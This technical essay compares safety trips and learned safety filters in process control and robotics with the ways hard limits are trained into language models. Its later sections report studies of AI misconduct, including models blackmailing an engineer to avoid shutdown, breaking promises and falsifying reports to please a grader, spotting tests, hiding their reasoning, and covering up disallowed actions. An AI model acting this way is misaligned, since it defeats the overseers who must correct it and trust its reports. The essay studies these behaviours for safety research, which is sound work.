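A trained policy usually contains nothing that checks its limits after training, so some designers put that check in a separate mechanism. Process engineers have long done this. A plant's optimising controller may hold a reactor near 180 °C, but if the temperature reaches 220 °C, a safety instrumented system (SIS) shuts off the feed whatever the controller is doing. The SIS has its own sensors, logic and valves. Its logic contains only a trip point and an action, so it never trades temperature against production.

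Limits that hold only on average are "typically insufficient for most engineering systems", according to *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025). A mechanism outside the learned controller can enforce a limit at every step, and engineers can test it without understanding the learned policy.

### What the plant standard requires

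IEC 61511 is the international standard for these systems. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the 2003 first edition unchanged as *Functional Safety* (2009). IEC's *Functional safety* (2016) has since replaced the first edition and expanded the rules on relying on the ordinary control system for protection. The clauses and figures below come from the first edition.

Engineers start by listing the hazardous events, their causes and their likely frequency. Where they can, they change the process itself to remove the hazard. They then assign the remaining risk to protection layers, such as alarms, relief valves and the safety instrumented system (SIS). For each SIS function, they specify the measurement, the trip point, the action, the response time, the safe state and the highest acceptable rate of false trips. After a trip, the SIS normally keeps the plant in the safe state until someone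 resets it.

Engineers must keep the ordinary control system separate enough that its failures do not compromise the safety instrumented system (SIS), unless they build the control system to the same standard. The two systems may share a sensor or valve, but if its failure would both upset the process and require the SIS to act, engineers must first show that the overall risk is acceptable. They must also look for common causes of failure, such as dirty fluid that plugs both relief valves and sensors.

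The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate?* (2017) gives plant owners five reasons to keep the safety instrumented system (SIS) separate from the control system. Separation reduces shared failures, makes the SIS easier to validate, makes it easier to secure against intruders, means less analysis, and lets engineers change the control system without touching the SIS. The last reason matters especially for a learned controller, since engineers may retrain it often and would otherwise have to revalidate the protection each time.

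### From integrity levels to accident rates

A demand is an occasion when the plant needs the SIS to act. The standard assigns each SIS function one of four safety integrity levels (SILs) based on its average probability of failing on demand.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
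| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

SIL 4 functions are rare, and the standard tells engineers to avoid needing one, for instance by changing the process or adding another layer.

Unless the ordinary control system itself meets the standard, engineers may not assume that it fails dangerously less often than once every 100,000 hours, or count on it to reduce any risk by a factor of 10 or more.

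These figures allow a small layers-of-protection calculation. Suppose a reactor explodes if its controller fails and no other safeguard stops the explosion, and the owners will accept one explosion in 100,000 years. One dangerous controller failure in 100,000 hours is about 0.088 failures a year, since a year has 8,760 hours.

| Event | Assumed probability | Frequency if the event occurs |
|---|---|---|
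| Controller fails dangerously | | Once in 11 years |
| Operators miss a separate alarm | 0.1 | Once in 114 years |
| SIS fails to trip | 0.001 | Once in 114,000 years |

Without the SIS, explosions would be 876 times too frequent. A risk reduction factor of 876 falls in the SIL 2 band, but some SIL 2 functions provide less. One that fails on 0.005 of demands would still allow an explosion every 23,000 years, which is too often, so engineers have to specify the required risk reduction factor as well as the SIL.

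The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. Suppose the controller, alarm and SIS all read the same temperature sensor, and a stuck sensor causes a tenth of the controller's dangerous failures. None of the layers responds in those cases, so the reactor explodes about once in 114 years, as often as it would without the SIS.

Replacing the controller with a learned one also changes the first row. If the new controller drives the reactor to its trip point ten times as often, explosions become ten times as frequent with the same SIS. The learned policy therefore still needs to be designed for safety, even when limits are enforced outside it. Shutdown systems have also failed in real accidents.

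### Masks and shields

The simplest counterpart of a safety trip in a learned system is an action mask, which removes forbidden actions before the policy chooses. If a policy would pick three actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, masking the first leaves 0.6 and 0.4 for the others. The forbidden action's probability is then exactly zero, which no finite penalty can achieve for a policy trained with an entropy bonus.

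A mask that considers only the present state can act too late. Suppose a tank must not exceed 100 litres, an open valve adds 10 litres per step, and the valve keeps adding water for two steps after the controller orders it to close. The controller has to give that order at 80 litres or below, so leaving the valve open for another step is safe only up to 70 litres, well below the tank's limit.

A shield works this out in advance. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues, 2018) brought shields into reinforcement learning. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) describes shielding methods in which the designer writes the rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "the valve never stays open for three steps", and an algorithm then builds the shield. In one study the review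 cites, shielded learners also learned better than unshielded ones. The main drawback is that the algorithm needs some model of the system to tell which actions are unsafe.

### Control barrier functions

Shields suit systems with distinct states and actions. For continuous quantities such as temperature or speed, engineers often use a control barrier function. This is a function h(x) that is zero or negative in every safe state, and the filter allows it to rise only slowly as the system nears the limit. If the system moves according to x′ = F(x, u), where u is the control input, the condition is

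∇h(x) · F(x, u) ≤ −α h(x), with α > 0.

The left side is the rate at which h changes. Deep inside the safe region, h is very negative and may rise quickly, but at the limit h is zero and may not rise at all. If the condition always holds, h(t) stays at or below h(0)e^(−αt), so a system that starts safe remains safe.

The filter takes the input that the policy proposes and solves a small optimisation problem at every step:

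minimise ‖u − u_proposed‖² subject to ∇h(x) · F(x, u) ≤ −α h(x).

It leaves a proposed input unchanged if that input meets the condition, and otherwise substitutes the nearest input that does. When F is linear in u, finding the nearest input is a quadratic program, which a computer can usually solve within a control step.

Suppose the controller for the plant with a target of 10 and a safety limit of 6 now sets how fast x changes, so that x′ = u. With h(x) = x − 6, the condition becomes u ≤ α(6 − x). A policy trained only to reach the target might propose u = 10 − x. With α = 0.5, the filter corrects it as follows.

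| x | Proposed u | Highest permitted u | Applied u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The plant approaches 6 ever more slowly and never crosses it. If a disturbance pushes x to 7, the filter forces it back down. A larger α lets the plant approach the limit faster and leaves less time to react.

### Adding slack to the filter

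Suppose the plant's cooling is weak, so that u cannot go below −0.3. At x = 7 the filter needs −0.5, and the problem is infeasible, as it can be in MPC. The usual remedy is again a slack variable s:

minimise (u − u_proposed)² + k·s subject to u ≤ α(6 − x) + s, s ≥ 0 and u ≥ −0.3.

If k is large enough, the filter applies full cooling and returns a slack of 0.2. Kushwaha and Biron describe this kind of filter as hard when the problem is feasible and soft otherwise.

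That description fits the linear penalty above, which is exact when k is at least twice the largest correction the filter has to make. With a quadratic penalty, the filter would violate the barrier condition slightly even when it could satisfy it.

### A filter that is itself learned

Writing a barrier function is hard for a robot with dozens of joints. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, trained the filter from experience instead. Their design has three main parts:

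- A safety critic estimates, for each possible action, the worst violation that will follow if the robot takes that action and then behaves as safely as it can.
- A filter network adjusts the proposed action. Its training loss is the squared size of the adjustment plus λ times any predicted violation.
- A task policy learns from the task reward alone, with the filter between it and the robot.

The critic has to predict future violations because a robot can be within its limits but already unable to avoid breaking them. In the simplest test, a point moves along a line, must stay between −1 and 1, and can accelerate or brake at a rate of at most 1. Stopping from speed v takes a distance of v²/2. If the point is at 0.8 and moving toward 1 at speed 0.8, it needs another 0.32 to stop, so it reaches 1.12 even under full braking. A violation was unavoidable from 350 of the 4,096 starts. In those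 cases, FAITH braked immediately and matched the lowest average peak of any method. It never broke the limit from the other starts.

Zhang and colleagues then simulated a humanoid robot walking near zones that represented people. They compared FAITH with a barrier function built on a simplified model in which the robot can set its walking velocity directly. The barrier gain is α in the condition above. In a harder task, the robot was pushed at the start of each episode.

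| Method | Walking, episodes without violation | Walking, return | Pushed, episodes without violation | Pushed, return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 80.37% | 2,428 | 21.53% | 123.2 |
| Barrier, gain 0 | 99.95% | 2,094 | 84.52% | 115.5 |
| Barrier, gain 1 | 99.71% | 2,362 | 78.56% | 117.1 |
| FAITH | 99.95% | 2,365 | 85.45% | 80.0 |

Any of these filters is far better than none, but FAITH's lead over the simpler ones is smaller. FAITH had about 2 unsafe walks in 4,096, compared with 12 for the barrier with a gain of 1, at almost the same return. In the pushed task, its margin over the most cautious barrier is under one percentage point and could be due to chance.

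FAITH's filter also depends on a penalty coefficient, λ, which rises to a set maximum during training. In the point-on-a-line test, cutting that maximum to a quarter reduced the share of safe episodes from 100% to 0.01%. Halving it gave 99.99%, and doubling it gave 100%. Enforcing the limit outside the policy therefore still requires choosing a coefficient. The choice is easier there because λ is balanced only against the objective of leaving actions unchanged, not the whole task reward, and setting it too high reduced return only slightly. But Zhang and colleagues claim no formal guarantee, and they report no safety statistics for their demonstrations on a physical humanoid.

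### Teaching the policy about its filter

Adding the filter only after training the policy often works badly. On a driving task from Safety Gym, Zhang and colleagues got a return of 19.2 with 100% of episodes safe when they trained the policy through the filter, and a return of 9.0 with 98.4% safe when they did not. A policy trained without the filter keeps choosing actions that the filter has to change, and taking the nearest safe action at each moment may give poor results over the whole run.

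*GUARDIAN* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect in Atari video games. Its Guardian replaces each forbidden action with the nearest permitted one, using a rule the designer supplies. It also restricts the learner to considering only the actions permitted in a future state when estimating that state's value. Without this restriction, performance fell in all six games tested, and in two of them it was lower than with no Guardian.

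In a separate comparison on five games, the full method scored between 7% and 59% higher than a Lagrangian method. In one safety test, it ran for a median of 9,634 steps before its first violation, compared with 4,156 for the best rival. A filter with a complete rule would never commit a violation, so the rule presumably missed something that the test counted. The paper's appendix still has placeholder captions, which is another reason to treat the figures with some care.

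Both methods keep safety out of the task reward, so the reward doesn't train the policy to stay away from the limit. Kushwaha and Biron instead recommend combining soft shaping terms in training with hard filters in operation. In the work they reviewed, filtered controllers had almost no violations in operation, while controllers with shaped rewards had violation rates of 1% to 10%, though the tests differed too much for a strict comparison.

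Their advice makes sense in terms of protection layers. In the plant above, the filter must correct the policy that aims for 10 at every step, and if the filter fails, x climbs to 10. A policy trained with a penalty might aim for 5.8. Once the plant settles there, the filter makes no corrections, and if it then fails, x stays at 5.8. The penalty therefore reduces demands on the filter, which still catches what the penalty misses. A designer can get both benefits by training the policy through the filter and adding a small penalty for each correction.

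### Learned controllers in working plants

A few learned controllers now run industrial equipment. In October, the Japanese automation company Yokogawa (2025) announced that several reinforcement-learning agents were directly controlling acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. According to Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone*, the company trained the agents in a simulator, evaluated their reliability, and then connected them to its existing control system so that the plant's own safety functions still applied. It extended their control in three phases. *Yokogawa Electric Deploys AI Solution at Aramco’s Fadhili Gas Plant* (Cook, 2025) reports savings of 10–15% in steam and amine, the liquid that absorbs the gas, and about 5% in power.

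These figures measure efficiency. A better test of the safety arrangement would be how often the plant's safety functions activated compared with previous years.

Such controllers are becoming an ordinary product. Yokogawa's Japanese press release *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026) announces a version of the company's CENTUM control system that supports them, on sale from 19 November 2026. *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), an automatically written French news summary from Le Fil IA, reports that the learned controller runs in the same station as the ordinary feedback loops and that operators watch it from their usual screens. It also describes a 35-day trial in 2022 on two valves of a distillation column in Japan. The plant later adopted the controller permanently and used 40% less steam than under manual control.

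By the logic of IEC 61511, a learned controller in that position is part of the ordinary control system. It should get no more credit as protection than the other control loops, and the plant still needs its separate safety instrumented system (SIS).

In building cooling, engineers have kept the learner further from the equipment. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes live trials by Luo and colleagues at a university campus and a mixed-use building. The learner used about fifty measurements to choose targets for a trusted controller, which operated the chillers. The survey does not count Google's better-known data-centre cooling as a confirmed case, because no public primary source shows that a reinforcement-learning controller ran it.

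In a home-heating trial reported in *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025), a fixed rule in a separate layer rejected any thermostat setting below 17 °C, whether it came from the learned controller or the MPC one. The paper states that this kept the house from ever reaching unsafe temperatures. However, the rule limits only the setting, so the house could still get too cold if the heat pump broke.

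Most building controllers trained without a model lack even this. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) finds that they enforce limits through penalties and early termination, with no guarantee at each step. It suggests three remedies: barrier functions, replacing each forbidden action with the nearest permitted one, and Lagrangian methods. The first two can enforce a limit at every step if their models are right, but Lagrangian methods act only during training. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) proposes a stronger combination for data centres, which would correct each action and test candidate policies on a simulated copy of the site before deploying them.

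### What a filter cannot cover

A filter's protection depends on the accuracy of its model. In the plant with x′ = u, suppose a steady disturbance that the model omits adds 0.5 to the rate of change. The filter still permits u = 0.5(6 − x), and with that input the plant settles at x = 7, where the input and the disturbance cancel. This is one unit above the limit, even though the filter's condition is satisfied at every step. Subtracting the worst expected disturbance from the permitted rate fixes this, but it requires knowing how large the disturbance can be.

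A barrier function can fail when its model leaves out a physical limit. Zhang and colleagues tested a simplified one that assumes a point moving along a line can change speed instantly. With a gain of 3, it permits a speed of 1.5 at half a unit from the limit, but stopping from that speed takes 1.125 units, and no episode was safe. With a gain of 0.5, 99.95% of episodes were safe, but the return was lower than FAITH's. Good models also get harder to build as systems grow. Kushwaha and Biron found hand-designed barrier functions in use for systems with up to about 20 to 30 state variables, and learned ones for systems with up to about 50 to 100.

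The filter also needs a measurement of the quantity it limits. Plants can measure temperature directly, but they often have to infer a product's composition from other readings. The new CENTUM version includes software that estimates concentrations from temperatures, pressures and flows. Any errors in such an estimate carry over to a filter that relies on it.

Designers can reduce these risks by making the filter more cautious, but this lowers performance. On the walking task, the return with a barrier gain of 0 was 14% lower than without the filter. A cautious filter may also bring a robot to a permanent stop. If the policy keeps directing the robot straight at an obstacle, the nearest safe action at every step may be to stand still. Plants have a similar problem with false trips, which is why the standard requires engineers to state how many they will accept.

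Sometimes no safe action exists. Cai and colleagues' convergence proof assumes that every state has at least one permitted action, which is reasonable in a video game but not for a robot that someone has just pushed. A plant's safety instrumented system usually has a known safe state to fall back on, such as closed feed valves, but a humanoid in mid-stride or an aircraft in flight has none. For these systems, the designer has to decide in advance which harm the filter should minimise.

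FAITH's humanoid shows how much depends on how harm is defined. Zhang and colleagues defined it as entering a protected zone and did not count falling as unsafe, so under a hard push, the robot gives up its balance and falls away from the zone. This is sensible if the only person nearby is in the zone. But if a second person is standing on the other side and no zone covers them, the filter will let the robot fall on them.

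One advantage of outside limits over a list of penalties for particular mistakes is that engineers don't have to foresee every cause of a hazard. A high-temperature trip works whether the cause is a bad policy, a stuck valve or something nobody imagined. Engineers still have to foresee the hazard itself, though. If a filter caps a reactor's temperature but nothing limits its pressure, a policy rewarded for production may raise the pressure to make up the lost output.

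## Whether a limit stays hard once it is trained into a language model

A filter can enforce a reactor's temperature limit because a thermometer measures the temperature. No instrument measures the harm in a chatbot's answer, so developers of language models mostly train limits into the model itself. Some make the limit a constraint in the training problem, while others write a rule the model must never break and train the model to follow it.

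People disagree about how much of a hard limit remains after training. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, argue that treating safety as a trade-off against helpfulness can lead to unacceptable responses in sensitive domains, and they want a constraint instead. A sceptic would answer that training only makes some responses less likely than others, whatever the designer wrote down, so a hard limit in the problem statement would become only a tendency in the model.

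### Separate scores for help and harm

Many chatbots are trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the language model is then trained to write responses that the reward model scores highly. If people give a single overall ranking, they have to weigh help against harm themselves. For example, when the prompt asks how to become a serial killer, they have to choose between a full answer, which is more helpful, and a refusal, which is less harmful.

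*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) separated judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. Annotators ranked responses once for each, and labelled a response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. The researchers trained a reward model R on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model C on the harmlessness rankings and safety labels. The labels set the zero point of C, so that harmful responses score above zero and harmless ones score below it.

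They first wrote the limit as C(y, x) ≤ 0 for every prompt x and every response y. Because reinforcement learning could not easily guarantee this, they replaced it with a limit on the average,

E[C(y, x)] + d ≤ 0,

where d is a safety margin that the designer chooses. A Lagrange multiplier, which training adjusts according to the average cost, sets the penalty.

The change matters because harmless responses have negative costs, which can offset the positive costs of harmful ones. If 95 responses have a cost of −1 each and five have a cost of 10 each, the average is −0.45. With d = 0 the model meets the limit, although one response in 20 is seriously harmful. With a margin of 0.5 this model would fail, but a model with four such responses in 100 would still pass.

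Dai and colleagues gave Alpaca-7B, a small open model, three rounds of this training. On their test prompts, the share of responses that crowdworkers judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. The model's Elo rating, computed from human evaluators' head-to-head comparisons, rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, the final model would win about 89% of comparisons with the original on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness. The multiplier was not the only cause of these improvements, because each round also used new human judgements, and from the second round the researchers attacked the model to find prompts that still produced harmful answers.

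Dai and colleagues separately compared the multiplier with fixed weights by training models on R − νC, with ν set to 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. The two lowest and three highest weights improved one objective at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but still fell short of the multiplier method, as judged by GPT-4.

This is good evidence against weighted sums, but it leaves one-sided penalties untested. Unlike a one-sided penalty, a weighted sum rewards extra harmlessness in a response that is already safe, so a high weight can favour a refusal over a safe and useful answer. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty in place of the adjusted multiplier. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) keeps the multiplier and applies it to models that take images as well as text. It divides the reward and cost terms by 1 + λ, so a large multiplier does not produce very large training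 steps. With λ = 3, for example, the reward has a weight of 0.25 and the cost 0.75.

### A limit with a stated confidence

A model can meet its limit on the training prompts by luck. Chittepu and colleagues deal with this by holding back some of the prompts for a safety test. They first train the model under a deliberately pessimistic limit,

mean cost + K × standard deviation of cost ≤ τ,

where τ is the permitted average cost and K depends on the required confidence and the amount of test data. They then measure the cost of the finished model's responses to m held-back prompts and calculate an upper bound on its true average,

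U = mean cost + t × (standard deviation) / √m,

where t comes from Student's t-distribution. If U is at or below τ, the procedure releases the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can go back to the earlier model.

Suppose τ is 0 and the developer wants 95% confidence, which makes t about 1.65. On 1,000 test prompts, the responses have a mean cost of −0.10 and a standard deviation of 2. The upper bound is −0.10 + 0.104 = 0.004, which is above zero, so the model fails. With the same mean and standard deviation on 2,000 prompts, the bound is −0.026 and the model passes. A developer with too little evidence therefore gets no model, which is the safer outcome.

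Chittepu and colleagues prove that the procedure's chance of releasing a model over the limit is no higher than the developer specifies, 5% in this example. The proof relies on an approximation that is good for large samples. They applied the method to three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters and report that it produced safe models with high probability and could improve both helpfulness and harmlessness over earlier methods.

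This resembles the integrity level of a plant's shutdown function because it gives the claim a probability that can be tested. But it covers only the average cost, on prompts like those in the test, with harm as scored by the cost model. In Dai and colleagues' work, the cost models classified 96% of responses correctly in the first round and about 85% in the next two. A test of this kind could therefore give 95% confidence about scores from a cost model that misclassifies about one response in seven.

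Chittepu and colleagues' cost model also has no fixed zero point, because they train it only on comparisons, without the extra terms that Dai and colleagues used to separate harmful from harmless responses. A comparison loss depends only on differences in cost, so adding 5 to every cost would leave the loss unchanged. Someone has to work out which value of τ corresponds to an acceptable amount of harm before the confidence level means anything.

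*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two other successors. RAD replaces the limit on average cost with a condition on the whole distribution of costs, which addresses the offsetting problem more directly. SafeDPO solves the constrained problem by supervised learning, without a reinforcement learning stage. The paper's own method, LARA, leaves the model's weights unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost as the model generates its answer. This makes a mistaken trade-off easy to correct, but the limit is no longer part of the model, so whoever runs the model has to keep applying it.

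### What a finite penalty leaves behind

RLHF usually includes a second penalty, with a coefficient β, for moving too far from the starting model. This keeps the text fluent, and it also gives the best policy an exact formula. The policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by

e^((R − λC)/β)

and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The exponential is never zero. Any harmful response that the starting model could produce therefore remains possible, however large λ is, much as an entropy bonus keeps every action possible.

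Suppose the starting model gives two equally helpful responses with equal probability, but one has a cost of 1 and the other has a cost of 0.

| λ/β | Chance of the harmful response |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 149 |
| 10 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 20 | 1 in 485 million |

At a ratio of 10, a service that received this prompt a million times a day would give the harmful response about 45 times a day. Greater helpfulness could still offset part of the penalty. If the harmful response earned 3β more reward for helpfulness, the figure would be about 20 times higher.

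Setting a limit instead of a penalty weight does not change this. The finished model has the same formula as one trained from the start with the final value of λ, and nobody can tell from the model's parameters whether λ came from a limit or a guess. Real training only approximates the formula, but the approximation doesn't add a prohibition. To bring a response's probability to zero, a developer has to block it outside the model, and Dai and colleagues accept that their model also needs checks before and after it responds.

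### Prohibitions in writing

Companies also write rules for their models in ordinary language. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to think and behave. The model is meant to weigh most considerations against each other, but not a short list of hard constraints, such as never helping anyone to make weapons capable of mass casualties. Because the model is not supposed to trade these off against anything, they work like the hard constraints of an optimisation problem.

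The list also avoids infeasibility, a problem familiar to process engineers in which no action satisfies every constraint. It restricts only the model's own actions and does not require the model to prevent other people from building weapons, so the model can always satisfy every constraint by refusing. Engineers make a similar choice when they keep the limits on a plant's inputs hard and soften those on its outputs.

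Anthropic explains why its list of bright lines is short in *Claude's new constitution*, the post that introduced the document. Bright lines make a model's actions "more predictable, transparent, and testable", and Anthropic uses them for "especially high-stakes behaviors in which Claude should never engage". But it warns that such rules can be "applied poorly in unanticipated situations". For example, a rule against discussing lethal doses would stop a model from helping a nurse avoid one.

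The nearest equivalents in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) are its red-line principles. One is that OpenAI's models "should never be used to facilitate critical and high severity harms". The document's chain of command governs how the model should "prioritize and reconcile" conflicting instructions. Some red lines bind the company instead of the model. In one of these, described in *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI promises never to use system messages (standing instructions that come before the user's) to compromise the model's objectivity on purpose in its own products, such as ChatGPT. Training a model cannot make that promise a hard limit, because only OpenAI's staff can keep it.

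OpenAI also argues against leaving everything to judgement. If it trained models to decide which instructions to obey according to its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Claude's new constitution* gives a different argument for bright lines, which is that they make failures easier to notice. A model that relies on judgement can always produce a complicated reason for what it did, such as having to lie to reduce a greater risk. Some staff will accept the reason, so the company may never conclude that its training failed. If the model had simply been supposed to obey, everyone could see that it had crossed a line. This is a strong argument because it holds even if the model sometimes breaks the rule.

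The objection about unanticipated situations is much stronger against a long list of everyday rules than against a short list of catastrophic harms, where a mistaken refusal is usually far less damaging than a mistaken agreement.

Neither document can make its rules hard through wording alone. Shany points out in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that the constitution explains little about how Anthropic incorporates it into training. Whether the model treats a rule as absolute depends on that process, and only tests of the model can show whether it does.

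### How far a trained rule carries over

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of this kind. In an earlier study, Anthropic had put models into fictional dilemmas in which they could reach a goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option in 22% of cases, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

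The researchers first generated scenarios similar to the tests and trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant never took the unethical option. They then tried transcripts in which the assistant also explained its ethical reasons. Finally, they trained a model on a different kind of conversation, in which a user faces a dilemma and the assistant gives advice.

| Training data | Size in tokens (word fragments) | Unethical choices in the tests |
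|---|---|---|
| None added | | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, right action | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, right action with reasons | 30 million | 3% |
| The same, more data | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | 1% |

Thousands of correct examples of a very similar situation had little effect without the reasons. The quality of the explanations also mattered for the advice data. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to better fit the constitution, the rate of unethical choices was 19%.

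Training on scenarios similar to the tests lowered the rate of misbehaviour in the tests but not in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues call this risky, because the tests stop detecting a problem that is still there. The model trained on advice did best in the audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on scenarios similar to the tests, almost never chose blackmail, but it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

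A learned rule can also be narrow. Almost all the safety training for the Claude 4 models used ordinary chat, and it did not prepare them for tasks in which they act through software tools. Adding descriptions of tools to the training conversations helped, even though the model never needed the tools. Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, so the rule it had learned was not a hard constraint in any useful sense.

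Broader training, on a large set of documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, did better. It cut the blackmail rate in one experiment from 65% to 19%, and in further experiments the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging results from training models on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AIs, partway between general training and the final stages. Documents about badly behaved AIs made the model behave worse in settings similar to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after training in reasoning. In realistic chat and agent tests, models trained on either kind of document scored about the same. The companies used different models, documents and tests, so the results don't contradict each other, but a developer cannot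 assume that Anthropic's method will work elsewhere.

Anthropic's own staff are also cautious. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions. Lindsey adds that Anthropic increasingly needs interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, to anticipate how training will shape alignment. Kutasov and colleagues warn that a score of 0% in their tests does not guarantee safety in every situation. Blackmail is not on the constitution's list of hard constraints, and a model may follow the listed rules more reliably. But the model learns those rules through training too, so claims that it follows them need the same kind of evidence.

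### What a penalty teaches

A model may follow a rule for the wrong reason, even if it also follows the rule in new situations. Suppose a grader, the automated process that scores a model in training, penalises every broken promise. One model learns to keep promises, and another learns to avoid whatever the grader penalises. They behave identically and get the same score, so a larger penalty cannot make training select the first over the second.

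Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call the second tendency reward-seeking. To measure it, they took early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities training run that included no safety training. They then trained two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other, the preferences were reversed.

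Each copy then had to complete a programming task that required a file-editing tool it had promised a supervisor not to use.

| Version of o3 | Promises broken, grader rewards finishing | Promises broken, grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points over the run. A second test, which gave the models an incentive to falsify reports to a regulator, showed a similar pattern. When the grader favours honesty, the late version looks more honest than the early one, so a developer who tested only that condition would be badly misled.

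Højmark and colleagues also used harmless matters of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks, so that ethics could not affect the choice. Averaged over 14 tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, the company's leadership and an invented EU law, though the increase was clear in some tests but doubtful in others. The models' choices changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader, so the models were not simply becoming more responsive to the documents.

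Penalties are part of the score a grader gives, and training on that score appears to teach some models to follow the grader's preferences, so training against cheating may teach a model only which kinds of cheating graders catch. However, the experiment does not separate penalties from rewards, and a model with normal safety training might behave differently. The effect also varies between models. In versions of two other models that had learned to cheat on programming tests, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

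### An experiment to tell a limit from a large penalty

If a model never breaks a rule in ordinary testing, it may have a true limit, or it may have learned a penalty that outweighs any gain the tests offered. To find out which, a researcher could keep the forbidden act the same and vary how much the model gains from it. Because a penalty can be traded off against gains, a large enough gain should overcome it. A model with a true limit may still break the rule when it doesn't recognise the forbidden act, but such mistakes should not become more common as the gain rises.

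The table applies the earlier formula to a choice between two otherwise equal responses. Gains and penalties are in units of β. The model with a limit fails to detect the forbidden act in 1 of every 1,000 cases.

| Gain from breaking the rule | Learned penalty of 10 | Learned penalty of 20 | Limit with recognition errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.005% | under 0.000001% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 0.00003% | 0.1% |
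| 10 | 50% | 0.005% | 0.1% |
| 15 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 20 | over 99.99% | 50% | 0.1% |

When a violation brings no gain, the model with a true limit has the most violations of the three, so counting violations in everyday use would rank the models in the wrong order.

The researcher should also vary the model's beliefs about the grader, using Højmark and colleagues' method. One copy would learn that graders penalise the forbidden act and another that they reward it. If the rule is a true limit, both copies should refuse equally often at every level of gain. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would be easier, but models may recognise this as a test. Højmark and colleagues show gpt-5.5 doing so and then choosing the style users wanted. Reading the model's written reasoning is not a reliable substitute either, since Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier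 Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

The experiment needs some models for which the answer is already known. A model with an outside filter that blocks the act has a hard limit, while one trained with a known fixed penalty has a limit that a large enough reward can outweigh. Højmark and colleagues checked their own method similarly, on models they had trained to please the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership. It identified the right party in most cases but was less reliable for the user. A control copy should also train on documents about an unrelated subject, because documents about honesty can change behaviour just by drawing attention to honesty. In the early version of o3, both sets of documents lowered the rate of broken promises well below its original level.

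A LessWrong commenter on *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* asked whether the method works partly because nobody yet uses it in training. If developers train models to pass the test, a pass will mean less, as happened with the blackmail scenarios, so developers should keep the test out of training.

The experiment can prove that a model will break a rule for a large enough gain, but not that it would keep the rule at any gain. If the penalty is 100 and the researcher tests gains only up to 80, the penalty will look like a hard limit. Even for the gains tested, if a model never breaks the rule in n independent trials, the researcher can be 95% confident only that the true violation rate is below about 3/n. Ruling out a rate of one violation in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 trials without a violation, and the result applies only to situations like those in the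 trials.

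## What happens to prices and limits when conditions change

The gain from a violation can change in ordinary use as well as in experiments, such as when a plant gets a new production target or a robot gets a new task. A penalty that outweighed the old gain may then be too small, even if engineers know about the hazard and measure it correctly.

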